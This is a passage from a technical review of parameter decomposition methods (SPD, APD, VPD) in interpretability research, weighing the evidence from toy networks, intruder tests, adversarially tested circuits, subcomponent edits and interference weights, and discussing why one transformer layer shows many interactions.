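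The main run is one of the four in this comparison, but its count here is about 30% lower than the 9,972 alive subcomponents reported for it elsewhere. The two counts aren't comparable because they define "alive" differently. The 9,972 includes every subcomponent with an average importance above one millionth, while the capacity test counts those that activate at least once per million tokens. Importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one millionth must have nonzero importance on more than one token in a million. If any nonzero importance counted as activation, the capacity test's count should therefore be at least as high as the other. Since it is lower, the test probably ignored small importances, perhaps those below the cut-off of 0.1 that Bushnaq and colleagues use in other analyses.

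A stable count doesn't mean that the runs found the same parts. For example, a plane can be split into perpendicular directions in many ways, and each split has two parts. To look for splitting directly, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the write vectors of a small run with those of a run eight times larger. They counted how many alive parts in the small run had more than one match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the features did, compared with only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run.

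The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because VPD parts match poorly between runs. The average best match between seeds is only 0.48, and a part with no match above 0.5 can't have two. It would be better to report what share of the parts with at least one match have several. Bushnaq and colleagues report similar results for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which helps somewhat, since more parts should have a match at 0.3.

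The test can also miss real splitting. If a write vector breaks into two perpendicular pieces of equal length, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original and still counts as a match. With five such pieces, the similarity falls to 0.45 and none of them matches. The flat number of alive parts is therefore the stronger of the two results.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can often work out what a network's parts should be when they design its task and keep it small. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on five kinds of toy network.

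| Toy network | What SPD found | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features stored in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | One part per feature | None reported |
| The same networks with an identity matrix in the middle | One part per feature, plus 2 or 10 parts that make up the identity matrix | None reported |
| One MLP layer with 50 neurons, computing 100 functions | 100 parts in the Up matrix and one component of rank 50 in the Down matrix | The correct answer for the Down matrix was uncertain beforehand |
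| The same task with the neurons spread over two MLP layers | 100 parts and one rank-50 component, both spanning the two layers | Results depend on the seed, and the parts are slightly too strong |
| 102 functions and 51 neurons over three MLP layers | 102 parts and one rank-51 component, both spanning the three layers | Results depend on the seed |

In the first two kinds of network, each known part is one column of a weight matrix. The MMCS between these columns and SPD's parts is 1.000 in all four networks. Because cosine similarity ignores length, the paper also compares the vectors' lengths, and SPD's differ from the correct lengths by 0.7% to 3.1% on average. APD's parts in the networks without the identity matrix were about 10% too short. One SPD run had 20 subcomponents available for five features, and the 15 extra ones shrank to almost nothing.

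The inserted identity matrix treats all five features alike, so it can be used to test for feature splitting. SPD split it into two subcomponents, the fewest possible for a rank-two matrix, but APD failed on this network.

The remaining networks learn to output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$, with half as many neurons as inputs. In the one-layer version, each Up subcomponent handled one input and acted on the neurons with almost the same strengths as the original network. But the run had exactly 100 subcomponents available per matrix, so the count of 100 isn't evidence that the method found the right number. The two- and three-layer runs are more informative because they had 400 and 500 available. Vigouroux and Sharkey later applied their targeted method to the one-layer network using only inputs 5, 10 and 15, and recovered exactly the three corresponding parts. This worked with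 as few as five subcomponents available and took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition.

In the two-layer network, the parts systematically push the neurons slightly harder than the original weights do. Bushnaq and colleagues couldn't explain this error but suspected poorly chosen settings, because it didn't appear with one or three layers. The dependence on the seed matters more for judging VPD. Although these networks have a decomposition that the paper treats as correct, some seeds produced a different one, possibly because of an unlucky start. Disagreement between runs therefore isn't enough to show that a network has many equally good decompositions.

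### An artefact that looked like a finding

The Down matrix of the one-layer network shows how a training flaw can be mistaken for structure. Before running SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues thought the matrix might contain either 100 separate mechanisms, one for each output, or a single mechanism that copies all the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD had found 100. With a well-chosen importance penalty, SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, which fits the single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's result was wrong because of a bad choice of $k$.

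With its importance penalty set too high, however, SPD split the Down matrix into roughly one subcomponent per input, much like APD's result. Someone who had only that run could have taken the agreement between the two methods as confirmation. The importances of the needed parts falling far below 1 and the high reconstruction losses were warning signs. The SPD paper treated the splitting as a normal result of too strong a penalty.

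The cause turned out to be the slightly negative masks that SPD allowed. SPD multiplied any raw importance score below zero by 0.01 and used the result as the lower limit of the mask, so a raw score of −20 allowed masks from −0.2 to 1. When Bushnaq and colleagues stopped masks from going below zero, the spurious splitting largely disappeared. Negative masks had seemed harmless because, if a part doesn't affect the output, scaling it slightly below zero shouldn't matter.

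They don't explain how negative masks caused the splitting, but simple arithmetic suggests one way. Suppose 50 parts judged unneeded would each add 0.1 to an output. If their masks are random numbers between 0 and 1, the parts add about 2.5 in total, which damages the output and discourages the split. If the masks range from −1 to 1, the contributions roughly cancel. Raw scores of −100 would produce this range, and because the importance penalty treats all negative scores as zero, lowering them that far doesn't increase the penalty. Less extreme negative scores would cancel part of the total. Negative masks could therefore have weakened the pressure against splitting.

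In their LessWrong post, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this wasn't feature splitting in the usual sense, because it appeared when they raised the penalty and not when they added subcomponents. A capacity test would therefore probably have missed it. Runs with new seeds might all have reproduced it, since they would have shared the same formula. Changing a detail of the training that shouldn't have affected the answer exposed it. Anyone who finds a surprising structure in a decomposition should likewise vary the mask formula, the penalty and the schedule, and check whether the structure survives.

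### A toy transformer and two sentences

The SPD toy models have no attention layers and don't process sequences. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs Smith trained a small transformer on a copying task. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers, and a residual stream of 16 dimensions. A special token appears once at a random place in a sequence of 64 tokens and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance.

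The known solution, called an induction head, has two steps. In the first layer, the token to be copied attends to the special token before it and so records that it follows that token. In the second layer, the final special token attends to the token to be copied and copies its identity. Of the 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, SPD used one in each of five matrices and 11 in the second layer's value matrix. They were active mostly at the positions where the two steps take place. The larger number makes sense because the value matrix must distinguish 128 possible tokens, and a single direction would not be enough for that.

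The decomposed model reproduced the output almost perfectly, but its attention pattern in the first layer differed from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, because the decomposition was trained only to match the final prediction, which depends on what one token attends to in the first layer. At the other positions the subcomponents can be inactive, and attention then spreads evenly over all tokens. Measuring the divergence only at the token to be copied would show whether the first step is wrong. Christensen and Riggs Smith acknowledge that the correct answer is hard to establish even for a transformer this small, and that most of their evidence comes from ablations.

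They also applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first MLP layer, two of these responded only to Bryant's name and one responded only to "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights made the correct sport much less likely, but the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

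Nobody knows the correct parts here, and decomposing a model on so little text can easily produce parts that the model doesn't have. Christensen and Riggs Smith often found many active subcomponents in the last layer, which let the other layers have almost none. A few new pieces in the last layer could write "golf" directly into the output without using the model's own mechanism. To prevent this, they replaced only a random subset of layers at a time, so that no invented piece could rely on the rest of the decomposition. VPD's random choice of matrices serves a similar purpose. The suppression results suggest that the three directions matter in GPT-2, but they don't show that the 96 subcomponents correctly describe how it recalls the two facts.

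### How far success on toys carries over

SPD passed nearly all its toy tests but wasn't good enough for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues write that random masks were sufficient in many toy settings, but that larger models revealed several previously missed problems, including how badly the parts could fail under the worst combination of masks. They also had to add the frequency penalty after seeing merged subcomponents. SPD had matched the known columns with a score of 1.000 despite both weaknesses.

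Toy networks are easier to decompose than language models. Their features appear independently and equally often, on 1% or 5% of inputs, while some mechanisms in a language model act on every token and others on one in a million. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that if inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output, and if training were free of noise and rounding errors, any importance penalty above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. In a language model, inactive mechanisms do have small effects, so the strength of the penalty determines which of them count as parts. Researchers can adjust the penalty on a toy network until the known answer appears, but they have no known answer to guide them on a language model.

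The toy models may also leave out computation in superposition, which decomposition is supposed to handle. The 100-function network seemed to be an example of it, but the SPD paper refers readers to a later analysis titled *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. If that analysis is right, SPD's success on this network is weak evidence about how it would do on MLP layers that hold more circuits than neurons.

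Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decomposition agreed with the full decomposition in the toy network, but in the four-layer language model it found far fewer parts than the full decomposition did for the same two prompts. Among language models, simpler training data seems to help. Bushnaq and colleagues found cleaner components in a two-layer model trained on simple stories than in the model trained on the Pile.

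Success on a toy model is therefore a minimum requirement for a method, and failure is strong evidence against it. A more demanding test would place a known mechanism inside a real language model. The SPD paper suggests inserting an identity matrix between two layers, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In a model with 768 dimensions, the correct result is 768 subcomponents that are nearly always active and form a single component. The paper also suggests checking the table that turns tokens into vectors, where each token should have its own part, but the published VPD run didn't decompose that table.

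An identity matrix tests only the densest kind of mechanism. To test a sparse one, someone could add to an MLP layer a small circuit that responds to a rare token by raising the score of another token, then decompose the modified model with several seeds. If every run recovers the added circuit but the runs disagree about the rest of the layer, the method can find a distinct mechanism, and the disagreement is more likely to come from the model. If the runs miss the circuit or split it in different ways, the method is probably the cause of low agreement between seeds.

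## Testing what a single part does

A claim about a single part, such as "this subcomponent closes angle brackets", needs its own evidence, because good scores for the whole decomposition don't show what any one part does. Most published claims of this kind start from a label for the part.

### Labels and the intruder test

Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each one, they gave the model up to 30 passages, each showing a token where the subcomponent's causal importance was above 0.1, with 20 tokens of context on either side. They also gave it tables of the tokens most closely associated with the subcomponent and required an eight-word label.

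Many labels fit well, such as the one for a subcomponent that is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Others leave out the main pattern. The labels for two query subcomponents don't mention that they are mostly active just after the first token of a text, and the label for one Down subcomponent doesn't mention that it matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun.

Intruder detection, which Cao and colleagues used to compare methods, tests whether the passages that activate a part have something in common, without anyone having to write a label. A language model gets five passages, four that activate the part and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't, called the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a version that highlights the activating tokens in the four passages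 and random tokens in the intruder, so that the intruder isn't identifiable just by its lack of highlights.

For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use a subcomponent's importance to decide whether it is active, and choose intruders with a similar density of activity. The scores improve drastically when a subcomponent counts as active only if its importance is above 0.1. With that cut-off, they are about as good as those of transcoders trained on layer outputs and better than those of transcoders trained on final predictions.

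Without the cut-off, even a perfectly coherent part could score badly. If 30% of the tokens where a part has nonzero importance were noise, four randomly chosen examples would all be genuine only 24% of the time ($0.7^4$). Bushnaq and colleagues justify the cut-off on the grounds that the model predicts almost equally well without the weak importances. That is reasonable, but the average of 205 active subcomponents per token includes those with weak importances, so the good scores don't cover everything in that count.

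*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports several weaknesses of this test in a model of protein structure. The judge's accuracy was 0.28 when the intruder came first and 0.40 when it came last. The highlighting also gave the judge a clue, which accounted for about 0.03 of its overall accuracy of 0.343. The feature was also active somewhere in the intruder in 5.8% of trials, which spoiled 22 of the 24 trials for one feature. A simple rule based on which amino acids appeared did better than the judge. For text, it would be worth comparing the judge with a rule that uses only the highlighted word.

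An individual part can also score well by luck. With 24 trials per part, a judge that guesses at random gets nine or more right about 3.6% of the time, so about 360 of 10,000 meaningless parts would score at least 0.375. An average over many parts is much more reliable than the score of one part chosen because it did well.

Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the part. A subcomponent could be active on German text but feed only into neurons that stay off on that text, so deleting it would change nothing. Judging by importance should exclude such a part, but the importance network is so large that it could possibly sort tokens into sensible categories by itself. Testing whether the model uses a part therefore requires changing the part.

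### Deleting two parts that close a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues study the prompt `< u , v`, for which the model predicts the closing bracket `>` with probability 0.547. The two parts with the largest direct positive influence on this prediction are Down subcomponents, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3.

| Deleted from the model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The layer 3 subcomponent | 0.158 |
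| The layer 2 subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

This is much better evidence than a label, because it comes from the original model with only these two parts removed. The change is also specific, since the lost probability goes to other delimiters such as `)`. The model still predicts a closing delimiter but no longer favors the angle bracket.

In log-odds, deleting the two parts separately lowers the prediction by 1.9 and 1.3, and deleting both lowers it by 3.2. Their effects on this prediction therefore add, and the parts aren't backups for each other. This is slightly surprising, because the layer 2 part also feeds two Up subcomponents in layer 3 that help predict closing delimiters. Either this route matters little here or something else offsets it.

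A large drop in probability doesn't always mean that a part has a specific role. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted all but one of the layer 3 attention-output subcomponents involved in this prediction, the probability fell only to 0.498. Deleting the remaining one essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this part sets the typical size of activations for many later parts and has no sophisticated role in the computation. The size of the drop alone would have suggested that it was the most important bracket-closing part in the layer.

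It therefore makes sense to repeat each deletion on text without brackets and compare it with deleting other equally active parts. The published figures come from a single short prompt, so they show that the two Down subcomponents matter on that prompt, but not how often they matter on others.

### Why small circuits look better than they are

Deleting two parts shows that the model depends on them, but doesn't show which other parts it uses. To find the rest, Bushnaq and colleagues start with every subcomponent that is important on the prompt, usually several hundred. They freeze these subcomponents and learn new importances for one prediction at one position, again with an importance penalty. The subcomponents that remain form the circuit.

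One version of the test used the importances directly as masks, which made it easier to pass, and the other used random and adversarial masks. For predicting the closing bracket, the first version kept 14 subcomponents and the second kept 158. The 14-subcomponent circuit predicts the bracket correctly with the importances as masks but fails completely under adversarial masks.

They report fuller figures for a second prompt, "The princess lost", where the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

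| Circuit for "her" | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

In the six-part circuit, four parts carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is a reason to doubt it. The circuit keeps parts that favour "her" but drops both the parts that favour other words and the parts that suppress those words. When an adversary turns some of the dropped parts back on, the probability of "her" falls almost to zero.

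Training circuits only with random masks didn't solve the problem. For the same prompt, this produced a circuit of 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" under adversarial masks was again below 0.0005.

In the bracket case, the adversarial test predicted the effect of a deletion on the original model far better than the gentler test did. Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the layer 1 attention-output subcomponents from the original model, which lowered the probability of `>` from 0.547 to 0.015. When they deleted the same parts from the 158-part circuit, the probability fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 with the importances as masks. This result partly answers the objection that the adversary creates situations that never arise in the model.

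The larger circuits aren't exact either. Under attack, the 150-part circuit gives "her" a probability of only 0.443, so it still leaves out something relevant. It may also include parts that serve only to defend against the adversary, because the masks here can be tailored to a single text, which isn't possible during VPD's training. Bushnaq and colleagues try to limit this problem by letting the adversary control only parts that were important on the original prompt. So 150 is a rough guide to the size of the computation.

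Another reason both circuits overshoot 0.586 is that Bushnaq and colleagues trained them to make "her" likely rather than to reproduce the model's uncertainty. Their method can also train a circuit to match the model's full set of probabilities at that position, which is better for explaining the model's prediction, including why it wasn't more confident.

A small circuit can still suggest hypotheses, though it can't show that the remaining parts don't matter. The six parts for "her" correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways in the 150-part circuit. A similar six-part circuit predicts "his" for "The prince lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only those six parts, the model still predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless the prompt indicates a woman, which one could test on other prompts.

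### Editing a part

Researchers can also test a part by predicting, from what it supposedly does, how editing it will change the model's behaviour, and then checking whether that change appears. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons aren't part of emoticons, and changing what follows all of them would ruin ordinary text, so the edit needs a part that distinguishes colons in emoticons from other colons.

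They found six Down subcomponents in layer 2 that are active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They picked one and replaced its write vector $U$:

$$W'=W-\Big(U+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)V^\top .$$

Here $u_o$ is the residual-stream direction that raises the score of the token "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of this subcomponent's activation $V\cdot x$ on emoticons. The edit made "o" much more likely after the first character of an emoticon.

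The new write vector takes effect wherever $V\cdot x$ isn't zero, including on tokens where the original part made no difference. To measure these side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the edited and original models over the 20 tokens before and after each place where the part is important, and separately over all text where it isn't.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which add a small trained matrix to the frozen weights. The adapters learned to predict "o" in the right places and to leave the surrounding tokens alone. With 10 training examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, the adapters had fewer side effects on both.

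So the edit isn't the best way to change the model if there is plenty of labelled data. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result promising but very preliminary. They used the first interpretable edit they tried, and some of the side effects may come from the layer between the edited matrix and the output. They also say they cherry-picked the example by choosing a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The result therefore shows that such parts exist, but not that they are common.

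The comparison has two other limits. Both the adapters' training examples and the measure of success used the tokens on which the chosen subcomponent is important, so the score doesn't show whether the subcomponent misses some emoticons, perhaps ones that the other five handle. The edit also discards the original write vector, so it tests what the part reads but not what it used to contribute. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" is a fuller test because it reused the model's own write vectors.

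A follow-up on LessWrong, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, shows how an edit can expose a wrong label. Using the same model and decomposition, it tries to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The author first rescaled 16 subcomponents, but most of their labels referred to foreign languages in general. Only one label, for a subcomponent of the layer 3 value matrix, mentioned German alone. The author then trained a single number, that subcomponent's scaling factor.

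About four tokens of German training text were enough to make the model's German predictions as bad as a uniform guess over its vocabulary, while its loss on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRAs needed about 32 tokens. The author notes that this comparison is somewhat unfair because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text.

The side effects on other languages are more informative. The author had mistakenly asked only for English to be preserved. The LoRAs often wrecked French, Spanish and Italian too, while the single-number edit left French and Spanish almost untouched. A LoRA restricted to the same value matrix still did a lot of damage to all three, so the choice of matrix doesn't fully explain the better result. The edit did damage Italian, and a closer look at the subcomponent's examples then indicated that it wasn't purely German.

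The best version of this edit reverses the subcomponent's sign rather than just removing it. The result shows that the part is specific enough to affect German and spare two related languages, which the label couldn't establish. It doesn't show that the model's German depends on this part alone, because a reversed part pushes predictions the wrong way.

### Connections that are real but useless

Some connections in a network are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these interference weights and study them in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Interference weights are neither mechanisms nor artefacts of the decomposition.

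Such connections arise because many parts share a small residual stream. In the earlier example of five features stored in a plane, each feature also produces readings along the other features' directions, and these readings have no function.

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, keeping the transcoder's error as a separate correction, and multiplied the matrices together to get the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part and on the output. This produced about 331 million "virtual" weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

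They score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and is an estimate of the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one deletes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For a weight $w$ that feeds the score of one output token $j$, the formulas are

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

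$$\text{helpfulness}=\mathbb E\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+s\,w\,\mathbf 1_{j=t}\big],$$

where $s$ is how active the source is, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbf 1_{j=t}$ is 1 when $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

Two invented weights show why size is a poor guide. Both have a source that is fully active ($s=1$).

| | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
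|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3, to a token with probability 0.001 that never comes next | 0.0045 | −0.001 |
| Weight of 1, to a token with probability 0.3 that comes next 30% of the time | 0.105 | 0.090 |

The first weight is three times as large but has less than a twentieth of the effect, and that effect is harmful. Turner and colleagues found a real case like this. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the prediction of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other contributions outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

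Removing the least effective 70% of weights across the whole model raises the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raises it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range are a mix of helpful and harmful, so a middling effectiveness score doesn't show whether a connection helps.

Removing the interference didn't leave a simple model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million helpful weights in total. Many of these estimates can't be distinguished from zero, but even the clearly helpful weights would number in the tens of millions. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only about 2.4% of the weights, ignoring how their effects combine, but that is still more weights than the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that choosing better parts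 would help, since the same model can be dense or sparse depending on how it is described.

They expect similar interference between the parts that APD and VPD find, though they didn't test this. For example, a large dot product between a Down subcomponent's write vector and the read vector of an Up subcomponent in the next layer doesn't prove that the two form a circuit, because they may never be active together, or other parts may always drown out the effect. Anyone who proposes such a connection should remove it while running the model on real text and measure how much the predictions change.

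One prompt isn't enough to tell whether a virtual weight is helpful overall, because it typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues therefore averaged over a billion tokens to estimate helpfulness for their samples.

### Large contributions without a specific role

A part can also contribute a lot to a prediction without being specific to the task. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) hold the attention patterns and neuron activations fixed at their values from one run. This makes the rest of the computation nearly linear, so they can divide a prediction into contributions from attention heads, MLP layers and input tokens.

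A component's contribution to later layers is often a good guide to its causal effect. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, one study compared how strongly components feed later layers with how much the model's predictions worsen when that communication is cut. Within a layer, the rank correlation was 0.72 to 0.96.

The exception appeared in GPT-2 small, on a task where earlier work had identified the circuit. The model should predict "Alice" after "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Components in layer 0 received a lot of credit, although they don't have that role in the known circuit. Chen and colleagues then used matched prompts in which no name repeats, which removes the task. In layers 2 to 6, components from the known circuit appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Layer 0 components appeared almost as often as before,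 which suggests that they act like a constant offset on every prompt.

Deleting the layer 0 components could still do serious damage. The earlier work found the circuit by replacing activity with activity from a different prompt, which misses parts that have the same effect on every prompt. In the bracket case, the attention part that sets activation sizes was such a part, and deleting it did serious damage.

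A matched prompt can distinguish these possibilities when one exists, but Chen and colleagues had none for a number-comparison task. For the closing bracket, one could replace the opening `<` with `(`. The two Down subcomponents should then contribute much less if they are specific to angle brackets, while the part that sets activation sizes should contribute about as much as before.

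## Judging a layer with many interactions

Tests on single parts don't establish whether a decomposition has split a whole layer in the right places. In the 67-million-parameter model, this question matters most for layer 1. Bushnaq and colleagues saw particularly many interactions in its MLP and write that this "may be an additional indicator" of a poor decomposition. "Additional" implies that they had seen other signs, but they don't name any. The most likely one is in their figures for the four layers, where layer 1 stands out.

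| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Share of the 9,728 available | L0 | L0 as a share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 38% | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 9% | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 20% | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 36% | 92.0 | 2.6% |

These figures cover all six matrices in each layer, and a subcomponent is "alive" if its average importance is above one millionth. Layer 1's L0 and number of alive subcomponents are both less than half those of any other layer.

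### Where the rest of the weights went

Of layer 1's 848 alive subcomponents, 386 are in attention: 15 in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. That leaves 462 for the MLP's Up and Down matrices together. (The paper gives attention counts only for layer 1, so the same subtraction isn't possible for the other layers.)

Each of the two MLP matrices can have rank 768, and trained matrices usually come close to their full rank. At full rank, the two matrices together need at least 1,536 rank-one pieces. The alive subcomponents supply at most 462, so at least 1,074, or 70%, must come from dead subcomponents or from the leftover part $\Delta$. The leftover part probably holds little that matters, because removing it from every matrix in the model raises the cross-entropy only from 2.71 to 2.72. Most of the missing weight must therefore be in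 the layer's 6,194 dead MLP subcomponents.

So VPD treats most of these two matrices as removable on almost every token. This could be correct. If the layer's inputs hardly ever vary along some direction, the model doesn't need the matrix's response to that direction.

But a subcomponent can also be dead because removing it raised the loss by less than the penalty for keeping it. At the end of the published run, the importance and frequency penalties together added about 0.22 to the training loss, with 205 subcomponents active on an average token. Keeping one subcomponent active on a token therefore added about 0.001. If removing a part raises the average of the random and adversarial losses by less than that on the tokens where it matters, the total training loss is lower when the part is marked unimportant. Removing five hundred such parts could raise the loss by 0.0004 each and 0.2 together,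 if their effects add.

The penalty is harsher still for a dense computation. With 32,768 tokens in a batch, a part that is important on all of them costs

$$0.0002+0.0001\times\log_2(32{,}769)\approx 0.0017$$

per token. A matrix that really used all 768 dimensions on every token would cost about 1.3, which is twice the final value of all the losses other than the leftover loss. If doing without that matrix raised the reconstruction losses by only 0.5, VPD would do better to give up on it than to describe it correctly. A layer with very few alive parts may therefore be simple, or it may be so dense that the training settings made a full description too expensive.

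The case studies don't help to decide between these. None of the MLP parts that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss individually is in layer 1, and the six-part circuits for "her" and "his" include nothing from its MLP. This MLP may contribute little to those predictions, or the decomposition may have hidden its contribution. Deleting the whole MLP from the original model and measuring the rise in loss would quickly show how much there is to explain.

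### What the interaction plots show

Bushnaq and colleagues show a heatmap and a histogram of interaction scores for each of the four layers, and describe the same blocks and stripes in all of them. They say layer 1 has particularly many interactions and don't comment separately on layers 2 and 3. They give no counts, so the finding comes from comparing the plots by eye.

Layer 1's plot could look busier partly because the layer has so few alive parts, so a handful of always-active ones fill a larger share of the plot.

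Frequent firing alone doesn't seem to explain why layer 1 stands out. The earlier estimate of a typical score for unrelated parts was 0.008 in layer 0. The same calculation gives 0.014 for layer 1, 0.016 for layer 2 and 0.017 for layer 3. By this estimate, layers 2 and 3 should show slightly more interactions than layer 1. The estimate is rough because it uses figures for whole layers, and the Up matrix may differ from the rest of the layer.

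Bushnaq and colleagues don't specify whether the plots include dead subcomponents, which matters because a nearly dead part can have a row full of huge scores. Suppose a part has an importance of 0.001 on a single token and zero everywhere else, and another part with the same write vector and activation has an importance of 1 on that token. The score in the first part's row is then 1,000. At least 2,610 of the 3,072 Up subcomponents in layer 1 are dead, so if the plot includes them, they could account for much of what looks unusual.

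### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model really mixes its computations in layer 1. The attention half of the layer may offer a parallel. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent there that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and looks back for a subject such as "it" or "there". It works with two key subcomponents whose roles overlap, one for "it" and one mainly for "there" but also for "here" and "it". The resulting detector often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues wonder whether layer 1 comes too early for a cleaner detector or the model is too small. The model could well have learned a clumsy detector, though a poor split of the key matrix could also produce two overlapping parts.

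If the model mixes its computations in the MLP too, the interactions should persist across seeds, settings and decomposition methods. Removing pairs of parts and measuring the effect on the output should also reveal them.

Another explanation is that the decomposition has merged separate mechanisms, or has collapsed to a few broad parts. Merging can greatly raise interaction scores. Suppose the 64 circuits in the ping-pong example's 8-by-8 block of weights are each active on 1% of tokens, independently of one another (unlike in the original construction), and all the weights are the same size. If every weight is its own part, two parts share a neuron only when they have the same destination, as each part does with 7 of the other 63. Those pairs score 0.01 and the rest score zero, so the average is about 0.001. If the parts are instead the eight columns, each part writes to all eight neurons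 and is active on about 8% of tokens. Every pair then scores about 0.08, so the average is about 70 times higher even though the weights are the same.

If this explanation is right, a stronger frequency penalty or a weaker importance penalty should increase the number of active parts and reduce the interactions. Individual parts should also have two unrelated functions, perhaps one when their activation is positive and another when it is negative.

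The interaction matrix could also be misleading. It ignores signs, treats all neurons alike, and gives a weak part that is always active a row full of large scores. If this explains the many interactions, the count of interactions should drop sharply when dead and always-active parts are excluded, and exact measurements on the remaining pairs should show little interaction.

| Test | The model mixes its computations | The decomposition merged or collapsed | The measure is misleading |
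|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with other seeds and sizes | Interactions stay | They may change, unless every run has the same flaw | They stay |
| Strengthen the frequency penalty or weaken the importance penalty | They stay | They fall, and more parts come alive | They mostly stay |
| Read each part's examples by sign | Mostly one job per part | Often two unrelated jobs | Mostly one job per part |
| Leave out dead and always-active parts | They stay | They fall somewhat at most | They fall sharply |
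| Remove pairs of parts and measure the layer's output | Strong interactions | Strong interactions | Weak interactions |

Measuring the output can expose a misleading score, but it can't show whether an interaction comes from the model or from a bad split. For example, when the 2-by-2 identity matrix feeds two ReLU neurons, it can be split into parts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). On the input (3, 0), these parts contribute 1.5 and −1.5 to the second neuron. The neuron outputs 1.5 with only the first part, 0 with only the second, and 0 with both, so the mixed difference is −1.5. The diagonal parts interact, even though splitting the same matrix along the coordinate axes produces no interaction.

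The interactions of always-active parts can be real too. But if the number of interactions falls sharply when those parts are removed, that is still useful to know, because it would mean the rest of the layer isn't badly entangled.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. A layer that really mixes its computations may be too dense for VPD to describe at the published penalties, so training would produce a few broad parts. The interactions between those parts would then come partly from the model and partly from the failed decomposition.

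### How far the evidence goes

Bushnaq and colleagues report no results for layer 1's MLP from the tests in the table. Some of these results could come from runs they did train, which include five seeds, four sizes, a control without the adversary, and a run with an extra loss on the hidden activations. They compare these runs for the model as a whole and don't report layer 1's interactions in any of them. Someone with the saved decompositions could compute about ten versions of the layer 1 matrix without new training. Mayner tried to compare interactions in this model exactly but got no usable pairs.

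A little evidence on merged parts comes from attention. Bushnaq and colleagues list the labels of the value and output subcomponents that line up best with each attention head in layer 1. Of the 28 different subcomponents on the list, four have labels that describe a contrast, such as "structural and formatting markers vs content words". Another four have labels for very broad or unclear activity, including one that mentions the lack of a clear pattern. These labels are consistent with merged parts, but there is no similar list for the other layers, and such labels are often inaccurate. Layer 0 also has a suspicious part, a Down subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues call polysemantic because it responds to both text about women and scientific text.

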